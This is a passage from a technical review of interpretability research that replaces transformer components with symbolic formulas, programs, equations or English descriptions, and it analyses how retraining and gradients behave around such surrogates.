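The compounding is slow at first and then speeds up. The first six replacements together raise the loss by 0.33 nats, while their separate increases sum to 0.25. Replacing block 11 alone raises the loss by 0.05 nats, but adding it as the ninth replacement raises it by 0.24.

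One likely reason is how the surrogates were fitted. Tan and colleagues recorded each block's inputs in the intact model. Once formulas have replaced earlier blocks, the later formulas receive inputs that differ from those recordings, and the errors compound. It would help to fit the surrogates in order, each on inputs recorded from the hybrid with the earlier formulas already in place.

It would not remove the problem, because the damage from skipping blocks also compounds, and skipping involves no fitted formulas. Skipping one block raises the loss by 0.05 nats, and skipping ten raises it by 1.57. *No Free Swap* (2026) reports the same pattern in GPT-2-Medium, an older language model with 24 layers. Removing three whole layers one at a time raised perplexity by 5.1%, 5.4% and 6.5%. If these effects had multiplied, removing all three would have raised perplexity by 18%, but it rose by 22.3%.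 The paper's explanation is that each removal disturbs the numbers that later layers depend on. A network can probably make up for a few missing contributions while others still carry similar information, but it becomes less able to do so as more are removed.

This makes single-block results a poor guide to how much of a model formulas could replace. Perplexity nearly tripled even when formulas replaced only the ten blocks, out of 28, that were least harmful to replace individually.

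### The block that broke the model

Replacing any one of the feed-forward blocks in layers 2 to 26 raises perplexity by 0.4 to 1.3 points. Replacing either of the first two blocks has a very different effect.

| Layer | Compression only | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +89.6 | +106.7 |
| 1 | +4.8 | +1,981.7 |
| 2 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| 27 | +5.9 | +6.3 |

In layer 0, compression causes most of the harm. The residual stream there still consists largely of the vectors that represent individual tokens, and 32 directions are probably too few to represent a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens.

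The model still works fairly well when the layer 1 block is compressed to 32 inputs and 8 outputs, so these must carry most of what the model needs from the block. But replacing the computation between them with formulas raises the average loss from about 2.4 nats to 7.6, at which point the model can hardly predict text at all.

A possible cause is a phenomenon in large transformers called massive activations. Sun and colleagues found that one or two early blocks, mainly feed-forward ones, add enormous values to a few entries of the residual stream for only a few tokens, chiefly the first one in the text. These values remain until blocks near the end cancel them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced them to a single early layer in each of ten models, including layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 2 in three models from other families. Neither group tested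 the 1.5B model, so it is only a guess that its layer 1 produces massive activations.

The guess fits the numbers well, though. Sun and colleagues report that the enormous values keep nearly fixed ratios to one another, so they lie along nearly the same direction. PCA finds the directions with the most variance and would pick this one up immediately, which would explain why compression does so little harm. Fitting a formula is much harder, because it has to return a value close to zero for almost every token and a huge one for perhaps one in a thousand.

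PySR's training data may have included very few such tokens. Tan and colleagues measured perplexity on chunks of 1,048 tokens. If they recorded activations in the same chunks, a random 6,000 samples would include only about six first tokens. A search that minimises squared error would distort the whole formula to fit those six, and the result could easily be wrong for other first tokens or return a huge number for an ordinary token.

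Errors of that kind would badly hurt the model's performance. Shi and colleagues took a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and blanked out the largest entries of the affected token before the attention blocks read it. The model's score on ARC-C, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 86.7% to 29.1%, not far above guessing.

Another explanation may be that the formulas contain a division or an exponential that produced an extremely large value on an unfamiliar input. Comparing the block's output with the formula's on first tokens and on ordinary tokens would show which explanation is right. Tan and colleagues don't discuss the anomaly, and their ranking kept layer 1 out of every multi-block hybrid.

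Replacing an early block can make a model's predictions much worse even when the replacement closely fits the block's output. In llama-160m, a much smaller model, Whipp found that a linear map explained 96% of the variance in the first block's output, but replacing the block with it raised perplexity by 76 points from a baseline of about 41. In GPT-2, the map for the first block explained less of the variance, 79%, but raised perplexity by only 2.6 points.

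### Is compression the bottleneck?

Tan and colleagues argue that the hybrids' loss comes from compressing the inputs and outputs rather than from the formulas. They say that compression alone does about as much damage as compression plus formulas.

Replacing a single block with the surrogate worsens the model's score about as much as compression alone does. In layers 2 to 26, the two differ by less than 0.07 points except at layer 13, where the surrogate is better by 0.21. They stay close for up to three replaced blocks, after which the surrogate does better. At ten blocks, the surrogate worsens the score by 19.7 points and compression alone worsens it by 58.7.

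Oddly, the compression-only model does far worse than a model with eight short formulas in place of each block, even though it still runs the real blocks, which have 41 million weights each. When seven or more blocks are altered, it does worse than skipping them.

This is probably because a real block performs badly on a truncated input. Suppose a block outputs the square of one input, which is always 1 or −1, so the right output is always 1. If compression discards that input, the block receives the input's average, 0, and returns 0. A formula fitted to the block's recorded outputs would return 1. In general, the best prediction from the 32 remaining numbers is the block's average output over all the inputs that share those numbers. Running the block on a single reconstructed input gives a different result because the block is not linear.

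Another result from Tan and colleagues supports the same interpretation. When they tested different amounts of compression on layers 7, 14 and 21, keeping more output directions at first lowered perplexity and then raised it. Perplexity would not have risen if compression only discarded useful information. The rise would make sense if the real block returns wrong values when its input has been truncated, because a narrow output then filters some of them out. Tan and colleagues themselves suggest that the extra directions are poorly conditioned.

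The surrogate beat the compression-only condition on 14 of the 28 blocks, so that condition is not an upper limit on what a surrogate can achieve with 32 inputs and 8 outputs. Matching it doesn't show that the formulas are as good as they could be. Their results would also match if both methods contributed little beyond the average output on these blocks.

Compression very likely does a lot of damage, partly because of how the directions are chosen. PCA ranks directions by how much the data varies along them, which can be a poor measure of how much the rest of the network depends on them. Whipp found a block in GPT-2 where a linear map explained 99.6% of the total variance but only 16% for the median output channel, because a single direction accounted for almost all of the variation. Eight directions chosen by variance could miss most of what such a block does and still explain nearly all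 of the total variance.

A fairer test of the claim would keep the same 32 inputs and 8 outputs and train a small neural network to connect them. If the network did no better than the formulas, the compression would be limiting performance, at least in untuned hybrids, whereas a much better result would mean the formulas were the limit. A linear map from the inputs to the outputs would also be worth fitting, since it takes seconds to compute and the experiment doesn't rule out that it would do as well as the formulas.

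## Replacing attention heads and internal representations

Attention heads, unlike feed-forward layers, combine information from several tokens. For the token at position i, a head computes

output_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V h_j,

where h_j is the list of numbers for the token at position j and A_ij is the share of attention that token i gives to token j. The learned tables W_V and W_O determine what the head copies from each token and how it writes the result into the residual stream. The shares depend on two other learned tables, which turn each token's list into a query and a key:

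A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

Q and K contain the queries and keys, d is the number of entries in each key, and softmax turns each row of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

Hayes and colleagues replace only the attention pattern, A, with the output of their Python programs, and the network still applies its own W_V and W_O. In GPT-2, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O are the same size, so half of a "replaced" head's weights stay in use. A program that fits A perfectly shows which tokens the head draws on, but not what information it passes on from them.

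Programs have one advantage over the feed-forward formulas. Their input is the text itself, which stays the same however many other blocks researchers replace.

### From attention tables to Python

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on TinyStories, a collection of very simple short stories, and record each head's table of shares.
2. Keep the largest 2.5% of the shares and list them as pairs of tokens in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens.
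3. Ask Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, to write a Python function that predicts the table from the text. The function can use standard libraries for arithmetic and for parsing grammar.
4. Score the program, show the language model the best and worst predictions, and ask for a revised version.
5. Keep whichever version scores higher on held-out stories.

Hayes and colleagues did this for all 1,664 heads in four models, for about $150. Some heads are very simple. In one head in GPT-2's first layer, nearly every token of a sample sentence gives at least 97% of its attention to itself. A program that returns ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere would reproduce this pattern almost exactly. Other programs pick the first token or use a parser to link grammatically related words.

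The score is called intersection over union:

IoU(A, Â) = Σ min(A_ij, Â_ij) / Σ max(A_ij, Â_ij)

Here Â is the program's table, and both sums run over all pairs of tokens. In a text of two tokens, the first token can attend only to itself, so its row is (1, 0) in both tables. Suppose the second token gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token and 0.1 to itself, while the program predicts 1 and 0. Adding the smaller value at each position gives 1 + 0.9 + 0 = 1.9, and adding the larger gives 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 2.1, so the score is 1.9/2.1, about 90%.

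Because every row adds up to 1 in both tables, the score depends only on t, the average share of attention that the program puts on the wrong tokens:

IoU = (1 − t)/(1 + t)

In the example, t is 0.05. Hayes and colleagues report that the best program for each head scores 69% on average in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% in Llama-3B. A score of 69% means about 18% of the attention is in the wrong place, and a score of 79% means about 12%. Their appendix gives lower averages, 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. The fourth model, BERT, was harder to fit. Its tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, which allows more complicated patterns.

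### Programs written for other heads

For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% of those in TinyLlama, the best program was one that the language model had written for a different head.

The program written for a head was the best fit for roughly one head out of 704 in TinyLlama and about six out of 144 in GPT-2, which is close to what chance would produce. If a model's library has one program per head, and the program written for a head is no more likely to fit it than any other, that program would still be the best fit for about one head per model.

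The language model often failed to describe the head whose data it had received, and most of the good matches came from trying every program on every head. In TinyLlama, the program written for a head scored 28% on average, while the best program for that head scored 67%. In GPT-2 the averages were 46% and 61%. Similarity between heads would not explain these gaps. If fifty heads all attend to the first token, their programs will be nearly identical, and the best one for a given head will usually have been written for another, but the head's own program should score almost as well.

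The matches are still valid, because Hayes and colleagues measured them on held-out stories. These matches show that many heads follow one of a modest number of general patterns. They are weaker evidence that a language model can work out what a head does from that head's data. The comments in the program chosen for a head also probably describe a different head.

### Running the programs inside the model

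Hayes and colleagues inserted the programs in order of score, starting with the best fits. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16%. They measured this on TinyStories, the same kind of text they had used to write the programs.

Two controls changed the heads in the same order. In the first, each head received a program from a different category, such as a grammatical program for a head that normally attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% by the time the first 5 to 10% of heads had been replaced. The second control set each head's output to zero. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, this did less harm than the wrong programs but more than the right ones at every level tested.

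In TinyLlama, the programs did no better than deletion until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. Hayes and colleagues attribute this to attention sinks. Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so the head always has to attend to something. Many heads put nearly all their attention on the first token and copy very little from it. A program that always picks the first token fits such a head almost perfectly, so the head is replaced early. Deleting it also has almost no effect, because it contributed so little. The programs do better than deletion once the replacements reach heads that contribute more.

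Attention sinks probably also explain why the wrong programs do so much damage. With the wrong program, a head that normally adds very little to the residual stream copies in content from other tokens, and later blocks have not adapted to it. The wrong-category control is therefore easy to beat. It is also imperfect, because the categories failed the researchers' own check for clearly different attention patterns.

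Hayes and colleagues then tested the models on six sets of multiple-choice questions. They could replace 30 to 40% of the heads without a significant drop in accuracy, and they conclude that their method "can almost completely capture the functional role" of that many heads. Their own control, in which they deleted heads instead of replacing them, undermines this conclusion. Deletion gave nearly the same accuracy as replacement until about half the heads were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Over most of the range they rely on, accuracy on these questions therefore can't be used to tell a good program from no head at all. Each set also had only 200 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

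The perplexity results in GPT-2 and Llama-3B are better evidence that the programs do something useful. But as in the feed-forward experiment, nobody tested replacing each head's output with its average.

### An equation for the internal lists

Attention shares determine where information comes from, while the lists of numbers, called vectors, contain the information itself. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) replaced these vectors with the output of an equation.

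A vector that represents a sentence has to record word order as well as the words. If each word had its own vector and the network simply added them up, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same total. McCoy and colleagues' equation avoids this by pairing each element, or filler, with a role that gives its position:

v = W(Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

Here f_i is a vector for the filler and r_i is a vector for its role. The symbol ⊗ is the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. Suppose that A is 1 and C is 3, and that the role "first" is (1, 0) and the role "second" is (0, 1). Then CA becomes 3(1, 0) + 1(0, 1) = (3, 1), while AC becomes (1, 3). W and b convert the result into the coordinates the network uses.

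The researchers choose the roles. Training then finds the vectors, W and b that bring v as close as possible to the network's real vector.

McCoy and colleagues began with small networks that reverse a list of letters. In each network, an encoder compresses the list into a single vector, and a decoder writes out the answer from that vector. They replaced the encoder's vector with the one given by the equation. When the roles were positions counted from both ends of the list, the decoder was right at least 99.98% of the time in each of ten networks. Counting only from the left worked badly.

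On every task and type of network, the 729 roles based on a letter's two neighbours did worse than the 21 roles based on its position from both ends, so the number of adjustable values does not explain the success.

### What the equation replaces in a language model

McCoy and colleagues then studied GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. For each task, they fitted one equation to each of the model's 25 layers of vectors. They used these equations to replace the vectors of all input tokens in every layer, except those in instructions and worked examples that were the same in every prompt. The model then generated its answer with its own weights, accessing the substituted vectors through its attention heads.

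In the best version, each vector combines a token with all the tokens before it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "helped" is the sum of contributions from "The", "spy" and "helped". Each word's role combines its own grammatical position with that of "helped".

| Domain | Task | Accuracy of the original model | Accuracy lost with the equation's vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Calculate expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3 | Above 96% | 2.36 points |
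| Logic | Choose the conclusion that follows from two premises | 76% | At most 2.36 points |
| Code | Predict what a short Python function returns | Above 96% | At most 2.36 points |
| Language | Make sentences passive, put them in the present tense or turn them into questions | 94% for passives, above 96% for the others | At most 2.36 points |

These are small losses for replacing so many vectors without retraining the rest of the model. But the figures measure accuracy, not how closely the hybrid's behaviour matches the original model's. In the logic task, where the original is wrong about a quarter of the time, the hybrid could reach a similar score while making different mistakes.

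McCoy and colleagues accurately describe the swap as replacing the network's "entire representation-generating process", but the equation does not solve the problems. It adds up one contribution per token, and a number's contribution does not depend on what the other numbers are. The equation can therefore record which numbers appear and where, but the model's own weights still have to multiply and add them.

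The equation is also less compact than it looks, because W contains millions of numbers per layer. Filler vectors have 100 entries and role vectors 50, so each tensor product has 5,000 entries, and W needs 5,000 numbers for every entry of the model's internal vector. People can read the equation's structure, but not the contents of W. The roles also depend on hand-written rules that assign each token its place in the code, expression or sentence.

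In one experiment, sentences were easier to reconstruct from the equation's vectors than from the originals. McCoy and colleagues trained separate decoders to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's vector for the full stop at its end. For GPT-OSS's middle layer, the decoder perfectly reconstructed 71% of complex sentences from the real vectors and 96% from the equation's. The higher score is a sign that the equation's vectors differ from the real ones. The researchers infer that the real vectors have the same structure in a noisier form. This is plausible, but the equation also starts from the correct words and positions, so it can restore details that are unclear in the real vectors.

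### Editing one part of a vector

If the model relies on this structure, changing one part of a vector should change the answer in a predictable way. McCoy and colleagues tested this on the original model's own vectors. To change a 3 into an 8, they computed

v_new = v − W(f₃ ⊗ r) + W(f₈ ⊗ r),

where r is the role of that number. They made the corresponding change to every vector that should carry a trace of the 3, in all layers. For the problem −2 + 3 × −4, the model's answer should then change from −14 to −34. Edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. Across 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each, the average was 90.3%.

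This is stronger evidence than the hybrid's accuracy. The edit leaves the rest of the real vector in place, including anything the equation misses, and the researchers know in advance which new answer to expect.

They could also move words. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they changed the role of "polite" so that the model responded as if the economists were polite. When the task was to put sentences into the present tense, such edits worked 98% of the time for adjectives and 89% for prepositional phrases. When the researchers edited only the word's own vectors, replacing words still worked almost as well, but moving them worked much less often. Information about sentence structure seems to be spread over the vectors of many tokens.

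Moving an adjective might only change its place in the word order and leave the grammar alone. To check this, McCoy and colleagues compared edits for two sentences:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, the edit moves "popular" from fifth to eighth place, but the grammatical change is different. If only word order mattered, each edit would also work on the other sentence. In this test, the matching edit always worked and the mismatched edit never did. The result was less clear for sentences with relative clauses. In one such test, the mismatched edits still worked 39% and 61% of the time, so word order probably accounts for part of the effect there.

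A close fit can also come from memorisation. If the filler and role vectors are long enough, each filler–role pair can have its own entry in the tensor product, and W becomes a lookup table. McCoy and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial network that gave each pair an unrelated random vector. The equation worked well on pairs from its training data but failed completely on new ones.

They therefore repeated the GPT-OSS experiments with some pairs left out of the fitting. In every task except arithmetic, the equation did much better on those pairs than it could have if the network had no shared structure. The evidence for a general scheme of roles and fillers is therefore weaker for arithmetic than for the other tasks.

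### Turning a small transformer into a short program

The two studies above fit a surrogate to recorded data. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) instead start with a program that computes exactly what the network computes, then delete as much of it as they can.

The program is written in a language with four main operations. `select` scores pairs of positions, and `aggregate` uses the scores to blend information across positions, as an attention head does. `element_wise_op` applies a function at each position, like a feed-forward layer, and `project` converts the result into scores for the next token. Most variables have one entry per symbol or per position, so a person can tell what each row and column of a table refers to.

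The translation is exact only if a fixed linear operation can replace each normalisation layer. It is also very large because every route through the network's attention heads gets its own variable. Huang and colleagues remove lines of the program that have little effect on the output, then try to replace the remaining learned tables with simple named rules, such as "the two tokens are the same". They count this as a success if the program's predictions match the network's at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs.

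One network with four layers learned to find the most frequent character in a string. Its full translation has 16,201,616 lines, and the final program has three:

1. Average the tokens seen so far, giving each position equal weight. The result is the share of each character in the string.
2. Use these shares as the scores for the possible answers.
3. Convert the scores into probabilities.

Another network learned to copy a string in which no character repeats. Its program first records, at each position, which character came just before. If the last character copied was D, the program then finds the position whose previous character was D and outputs the character there. Researchers had already found attention heads that do this, called induction heads, in language models.

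Huang and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 150. On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, at least one network still worked on the longer strings, and the method turned these networks into short programs. It failed on the other three tasks, which included binary addition. Huang and colleagues also trained networks to recognise 17 simple formal languages, such as strings of correctly nested brackets. Fourteen of these networks worked on the longer strings, and the method produced programs for nine of them. It produced none for the three networks that failed on the longer strings.

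Huang and colleagues see this as evidence that networks which generalise to longer inputs often run simple algorithms internally. The two are related, but only loosely. In one set of ten networks, none passed the test on long strings, yet two could be turned into programs. Part of the connection may also come from how translation is tested, because a program has to reproduce the network's errors on long strings as well as its correct answers. The researchers checked six networks that were nearly perfect on short strings and poor on long ones. Three of them became translatable when the program had to match the network only on short strings.

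The finished programs are not always easy to read. Named rules replaced only 34% of the `select` operations and 19% of the feed-forward ones. The remaining operations contain learned tables or functions, which a person has to interpret from heat maps or sample inputs and outputs.

Unlike the other surrogates in this section, the program performs the network's whole task. This is realistic for a small network that does one thing. Huang and colleagues doubt that an entire language model could become a short program, because its training data is so varied, but they suggest it may contain short programs for particular tasks. Nobody has yet used their method to look for such programs in a language model.

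### Replacing neurons with English sentences

The loosest kind of surrogate is a description in words. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried to compute the output of one feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, from sentences describing its neurons.

Each of the layer's own neurons responds to too many unrelated things to be described in a sentence. Paulo and Belrose therefore trained a wider substitute layer with 32,768 neurons, of which only 32 are active on any token. This substitution alone raised the model's loss to that of a version trained on a quarter of the data.

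A language model then wrote a one-sentence explanation of each neuron, based on texts that activated it. To run the layer, Paulo and Belrose used another model, Llama 3 8B, to rate how strongly the last token of the current text fitted each explanation. They replaced the neurons' activity with these ratings but kept the learned weights that turn this activity into the layer's output.

The raw ratings were far too high and left the model about as bad as one that had barely been trained. Paulo and Belrose corrected them by rank. For example, they replaced a rating higher than 99% of the ratings for a neuron with a value higher than 99% of that neuron's true activity levels.

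Even after this correction, replacing all the neurons increased the loss by about as much as setting the layer's output to zero. Replacing a random selection of neurons was worse than zeroing.

The main problem was false alarms, where Llama gave nonzero values to inactive neurons. Even if it had correctly left 99% of the inactive neurons at zero, the remaining 1% would be about 327 neurons, ten times the number that should be active. In practice it got only about 80% right, which means more than 6,000 false alarms per token. The correction by rank removes most of these but also switches off many neurons that should be active.

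An explanation such as "male pronouns" can be true of a neuron but useless for computing its activations, because it doesn't distinguish the male pronouns that activate the neuron from those that don't. An English explanation also needs a second neural network to interpret it, unlike a Python program. That second network, Llama 3 8B, is about fifty times the size of the whole model under study and has to run once for each of the 32,768 neurons on every token.

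Paulo and Belrose's surrogate did beat the zeroed layer in one version, but there they corrected the ratings using the neurons' true activity on the test texts, which gave the surrogate information about the answers it was supposed to predict. They expect that a larger sample of ratings would have a similar effect, but their 10,000 test texts already took 327 million predictions. Better explanations or a stronger model than Llama 3 8B might also help. The predictions would have to be very accurate, however, because even if 99.9% of the inactive neurons were correctly predicted to be inactive, there would still be about as many false alarms as neurons that should be active.

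## How the rest of the network trains around a fixed formula

In most of the language-model experiments above, the researchers inserted a formula into the network and left every other weight unchanged. If training continues with the formula in place, the other weights can adjust to reduce the damage. The formula affects how the weights after it train mainly through its output values, and how the weights before it train through its slopes as well.

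### The gradients after a swap

Write the hybrid as three steps:

h = E(x), u = s(h), y = D(u)

Training needs to know how much the loss L changes when a weight changes slightly. The chain rule gives the answer by multiplying the effects along the path from the weight to the loss. For a weight w_D after the block, that path does not pass through the formula:

∂L/∂w_D = ∂L/∂y · ∂D(u)/∂w_D

The original network has the same expression, except that u = f(h) instead of u = s(h). The weights after the block therefore train in the ordinary way, but on new inputs. For example, if the formula's output is always 10% too small, these weights can learn to scale it up.

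For a weight w_E before the block, the path runs through the formula:

∂L/∂w_E = ∂L/∂u · s′(h) · ∂h/∂w_E

Here s′(h) is the formula's slope, or how much its output changes per unit change in its input. The original network has the block's own slope, f′(h), in that position. For a block with many inputs and outputs, the slope is a table with one entry for each input-output pair.

The formula's slope is correct for training the hybrid, since a small enough step using these gradients lowers the hybrid's loss. But this slope may differ greatly from the original component's slope, f′(h), and then the earlier weights move in a direction that would not have helped the original network.

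In a transformer, the residual stream reduces the effect. Leaving normalisation aside, the block's step computes h + s(h), which has slope 1 + s′(h), so earlier layers receive a gradient even if the formula is flat. But the gradient through the surrogate itself can be very restricted. The Qwen surrogates described earlier pass 32 numbers into eight formulas, so for any one token, that gradient can vary in at most eight directions out of 1,536. Tan and colleagues did not retrain those hybrids, so nobody knows how much this matters.

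Python programs for attention heads are a more extreme case, because a program that computes the attention shares from the text has no gradient with respect to h. Earlier layers would still receive gradients through the content that the head copies, but the resulting updates could not change where the head attends.

### A cube replaced by a straight line

Suppose the block computes f(h) = h³ and its inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. To keep things simple, let E and D pass their inputs on unchanged, so the right answer is x³. A linear surrogate ah has an average squared error of

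1/7 − 2a/5 + a²/3,

which is smallest at a = 0.6, where it equals about 0.0229. A surrogate that always returned zero would have an error of 1/7, or 0.143, so the line removes 84% of it. Its slopes are much worse than that figure suggests.

| h | Block, h³ | Surrogate, 0.6h | Block's slope, 3h² | Surrogate's slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
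| 0.775 | 0.465 | 0.465 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.6 |

At h = 0.775 the formula and the original block give the same output, but the block is three times as steep as the formula. For the same output error, at h = 1 a weight before the formula gets a gradient one-fifth as large as it would get through the original block, and at h = 0.2 it gets one five times as large.

Retraining can easily repair some errors. Suppose the surrogate had been 0.5h, with an error of 0.0262. A later weight of 1.2 turns this into 0.6h and brings the error back to 0.0229. Because the surrogate is linear, an earlier weight of 1.2 would have the same effect. If there is one such weight on each side, and both start at 1 and learn at the same rate, each ends up near 1.095, for a combined factor of about 1.2.

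The remaining error is in the shape, and later layers can't remove it just by scaling the output or adding a constant, because a straight line stays straight either way.

A layer that can learn curves is another matter. If E can learn x³/0.6, the surrogate multiplies this by 0.6 and the output is exactly x³. The error falls to zero while the formula stays the same. But the cubing now happens in E, and the surrogate's input reaches 1/0.6 = 1.67, well outside the range used to fit it. A flexible enough D could also do the cubing, by computing (u/0.6)³. This is how a retrained hybrid can score perfectly with a formula that describes the block badly. (Whether real networks behave like this is a matter for a later section.)

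Putting the original block back shows how the weights around it have changed. SymTorch's `switch_to_block` command, listed in its *API Reference*, restores the block but does not undo any retraining of those weights. In the example with two weights of 1.095, the restored network would compute 1.44x³. If E had learned x³/0.6, the restored network would compute 4.63x⁹. In both cases the weights suit the surrogate and no longer suit the block they were originally trained with, which is called co-adaptation.

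### Close values, wrong slopes

The straight line is a crude fit, and one might expect a closer fit to have better slopes. That is often true, but nothing guarantees it. Yao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Derivative-Informed Fourier Neural Operator*, give a simple counterexample. Take the function x² between −1 and 1 and approximate it by

x² + (1/k) sin(kπx).

The error is at most 1/k, so it approaches zero as k grows. But the approximation's slope is 2x + π cos(kπx), and the second term swings between −π and π for every k. The true slope is never steeper than 2, so the ripple can reverse its sign anywhere in the interval. At k = 100, the approximation is off by at most 0.01 but has about a hundred small dips. Gradient descent that starts at 0.8 and takes small steps will stop in a nearby dip instead of continuing to the minimum at 0.

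Yao and colleagues study networks that stand in for slow physics simulations while an optimiser searches for the best input. They prove a bound on how far wrong the search can go. When it comes to rest, the slope of the true objective is at most a constant times

e₀ + e₁ + e₀e₁,

where e₀ is the surrogate's error in values at that point and e₁ is its error in slopes. The constant depends on the problem and on the size of the quantities involved. Reducing e₀ alone is therefore not enough to guarantee a good answer.

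Their optimiser uses the surrogate only as a guide to improving the real system, whereas the loss of a hybrid already includes the formula. Ripples in the formula are therefore real features of the hybrid's loss, and they can still trap the weights in earlier layers. The bound applies more directly if someone plans to retrain the weights around the formula and then restore the original block.

Short formulas are less able to ripple than large networks, but the search for them normally scores only their values, not their slopes. A formula containing a sine can still ripple, and one containing division can become very steep. At x = 0.01, for example, 1/x is 100 and its slope is −10,000, so a single input close to the point where a formula divides by zero can dominate a training step.

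Yao and colleagues' remedy is to fit the slopes too, adding the squared error in slopes to the squared error in values. This is feasible for a block in a network because the software that computes gradients can also compute the block's slopes. The number of slopes is the number of inputs times the number of outputs, so a feed-forward block with 1,536 of each has about 2.4 million slopes per token, while a version compressed to 32 inputs and 8 outputs has 256. Yao and colleagues also use compression to make their slope data manageable.

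Fitting slopes helps only if the formula has a suitable form. For the cube, giving errors in value and slope equal weight changes the best line from 0.6h to 0.9h. The average squared error in slope falls only from 0.96 to 0.81, while the average squared error in value more than doubles, from 0.0229 to 0.0529. A straight line has only one slope, so it can't match a block whose slope varies from 0 to 3. Adding a cubic term would fix both errors.

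### Freezing the constants or training them

A formula's constants can be trained in the same way as weights. The gradient for a constant c inside the formula is

∂L/∂c = ∂L/∂u · ∂s/∂c.

SymTorch keeps a formula's constants fixed, and its reference manual lists no option for training them. Researchers looking for the true law behind the data have usually trained the constants, because a formula fitted to a network inherits the network's mistakes.

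SymTorch's *SymbolicModel Demo* contains a small example of this. It trains a network on noisy samples of

x₀² + 3 sin x₄ − 4,

with both variables between 0 and 1. For the trained network, the search prefers x₀ sin x₀ + 2.64 sin x₄ − 3.76. When the search receives the exact function instead of the network, it recovers the function perfectly, so the wrong constants probably come from the network.

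Training the two constants on clean data would correct the first to 3, but the second would settle near −3.97 instead of −4. The formula still contains x₀ sin x₀ instead of x₀², and this term is too small by 0.03 on average, so the second constant shifts to make up the difference. Even with all the other weights frozen, a trained constant can compensate for an error elsewhere in the formula.

When the form is right, training the constants works very well. *Symbolic Regression*, a worked example that also appears in Patrick Kidger's 2021 thesis, starts from a network that has learned two equations of motion:

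dx/dt = y/(1 + y), dy/dt = −x/(1 + x)

The search finds both forms, but with constants of 1.012 and 1.047 where the equations have 1. The formulas then replace the network, and after 500 steps of gradient descent on the original data, both constants round to 1.00.

The search had also found a formula for the second equation that matched the network more than six times as closely, but its constant was 1.22, where the true equation has 1. That formula would have described the network more accurately but the system that produced the data less accurately. To explain the network, it is therefore better to freeze the constants after fitting them, because training them on the data makes the formula describe the data instead.

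In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) gave a graph network 30 years of positions and accelerations for 31 bodies in the solar system, but not their masses. Each body had one trainable number to serve as its mass, and a neural network computed the force between each pair. Symbolic regression on the force network returned Newton's law of gravitation. They then replaced the force network with this law and retrained both the gravitational constant in the formula and the masses outside it.

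The average error in the masses fell from about 9.1% to 1.6%, probably because the masses had previously trained alongside an imperfect force network and had partly compensated for its errors. The correct law left much less to compensate for. After retraining, the remaining errors were more strongly concentrated in bodies that have little effect on the others. Physics predicts this pattern, because a body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so the data reveal its mass only through its pull on other bodies.

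Retraining can also test whether the form of a formula is right. *KAN* (2024) describes a type of network with an adjustable curve on each connection. A user who thinks that a curve looks like a sine can replace it with

c · sin(az + b) + d,

where z is the curve's input. The program fits a, b, c and d to recorded inputs and outputs. Once the user has replaced every curve, only these constants remain to be trained. If the loss then drops to the limit of the computer's precision, *KAN* treats this as proof of the correct formula. In its example, the network recovers exp(sin(πx) + y²).

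For the cube, the same test would correctly reject the straight line, because training the line's constants would leave the error at 0.0229. The test works only if nothing else in the network can adapt. If a flexible layer came before the formula, the loss would fall to zero even with the wrong formula. The test also needs data without noise and a task that some short formula solves exactly, so it could not work in this form for a block in a language model.

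### What retraining did in the Lorenz experiment

Tan and colleagues tested retraining in the Lorenz experiment described earlier. The encoder reduces the ten observed channels to three coordinates using 30 weights and three added constants. An MLP with two hidden layers of 64 units and 4,611 parameters then computes how the three coordinates change. The decoder converts the result back to ten channels by reversing the encoder, so it adds no parameters. When formulas replace the MLP, only the encoder's 33 parameters can be trained.

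The original network trained for up to 3,000 epochs, or passes through the data, and stopped early if its loss on validation data no longer improved. After the swap, Tan and colleagues kept the formulas fixed and trained the encoder for 200 epochs. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to a tenth of its earlier value.

The training data was the first half of one long simulated path. The table gives the average squared errors on the second half.

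| Model | Test error | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.18 | 0.09% |
| Untuned hybrid | 15.65 | 0.18% |
| Retrained hybrid | 12.66 | 0.15% |

All three predict very well, but the swap nearly doubles the error. Retraining recovers

(15.65 − 12.66) / (15.65 − 8.18) = 40%

of the loss in accuracy.

The design limits what retraining can do here, because the linear encoder cannot take over the MLP's nonlinear computation as the flexible layer took over the cubing. Mostly it can rotate, stretch and shift the coordinates, and the decoder reverses the stretching and rotation. If the encoder doubles a coordinate h, the decoder halves the result. A linear term in a formula comes out unchanged, but a squared term doubles, from h² to ½(2h)² = 2h². The printed formulas stay fixed, but retraining can change their effect in the same way as adjusting certain combinations of their constants.

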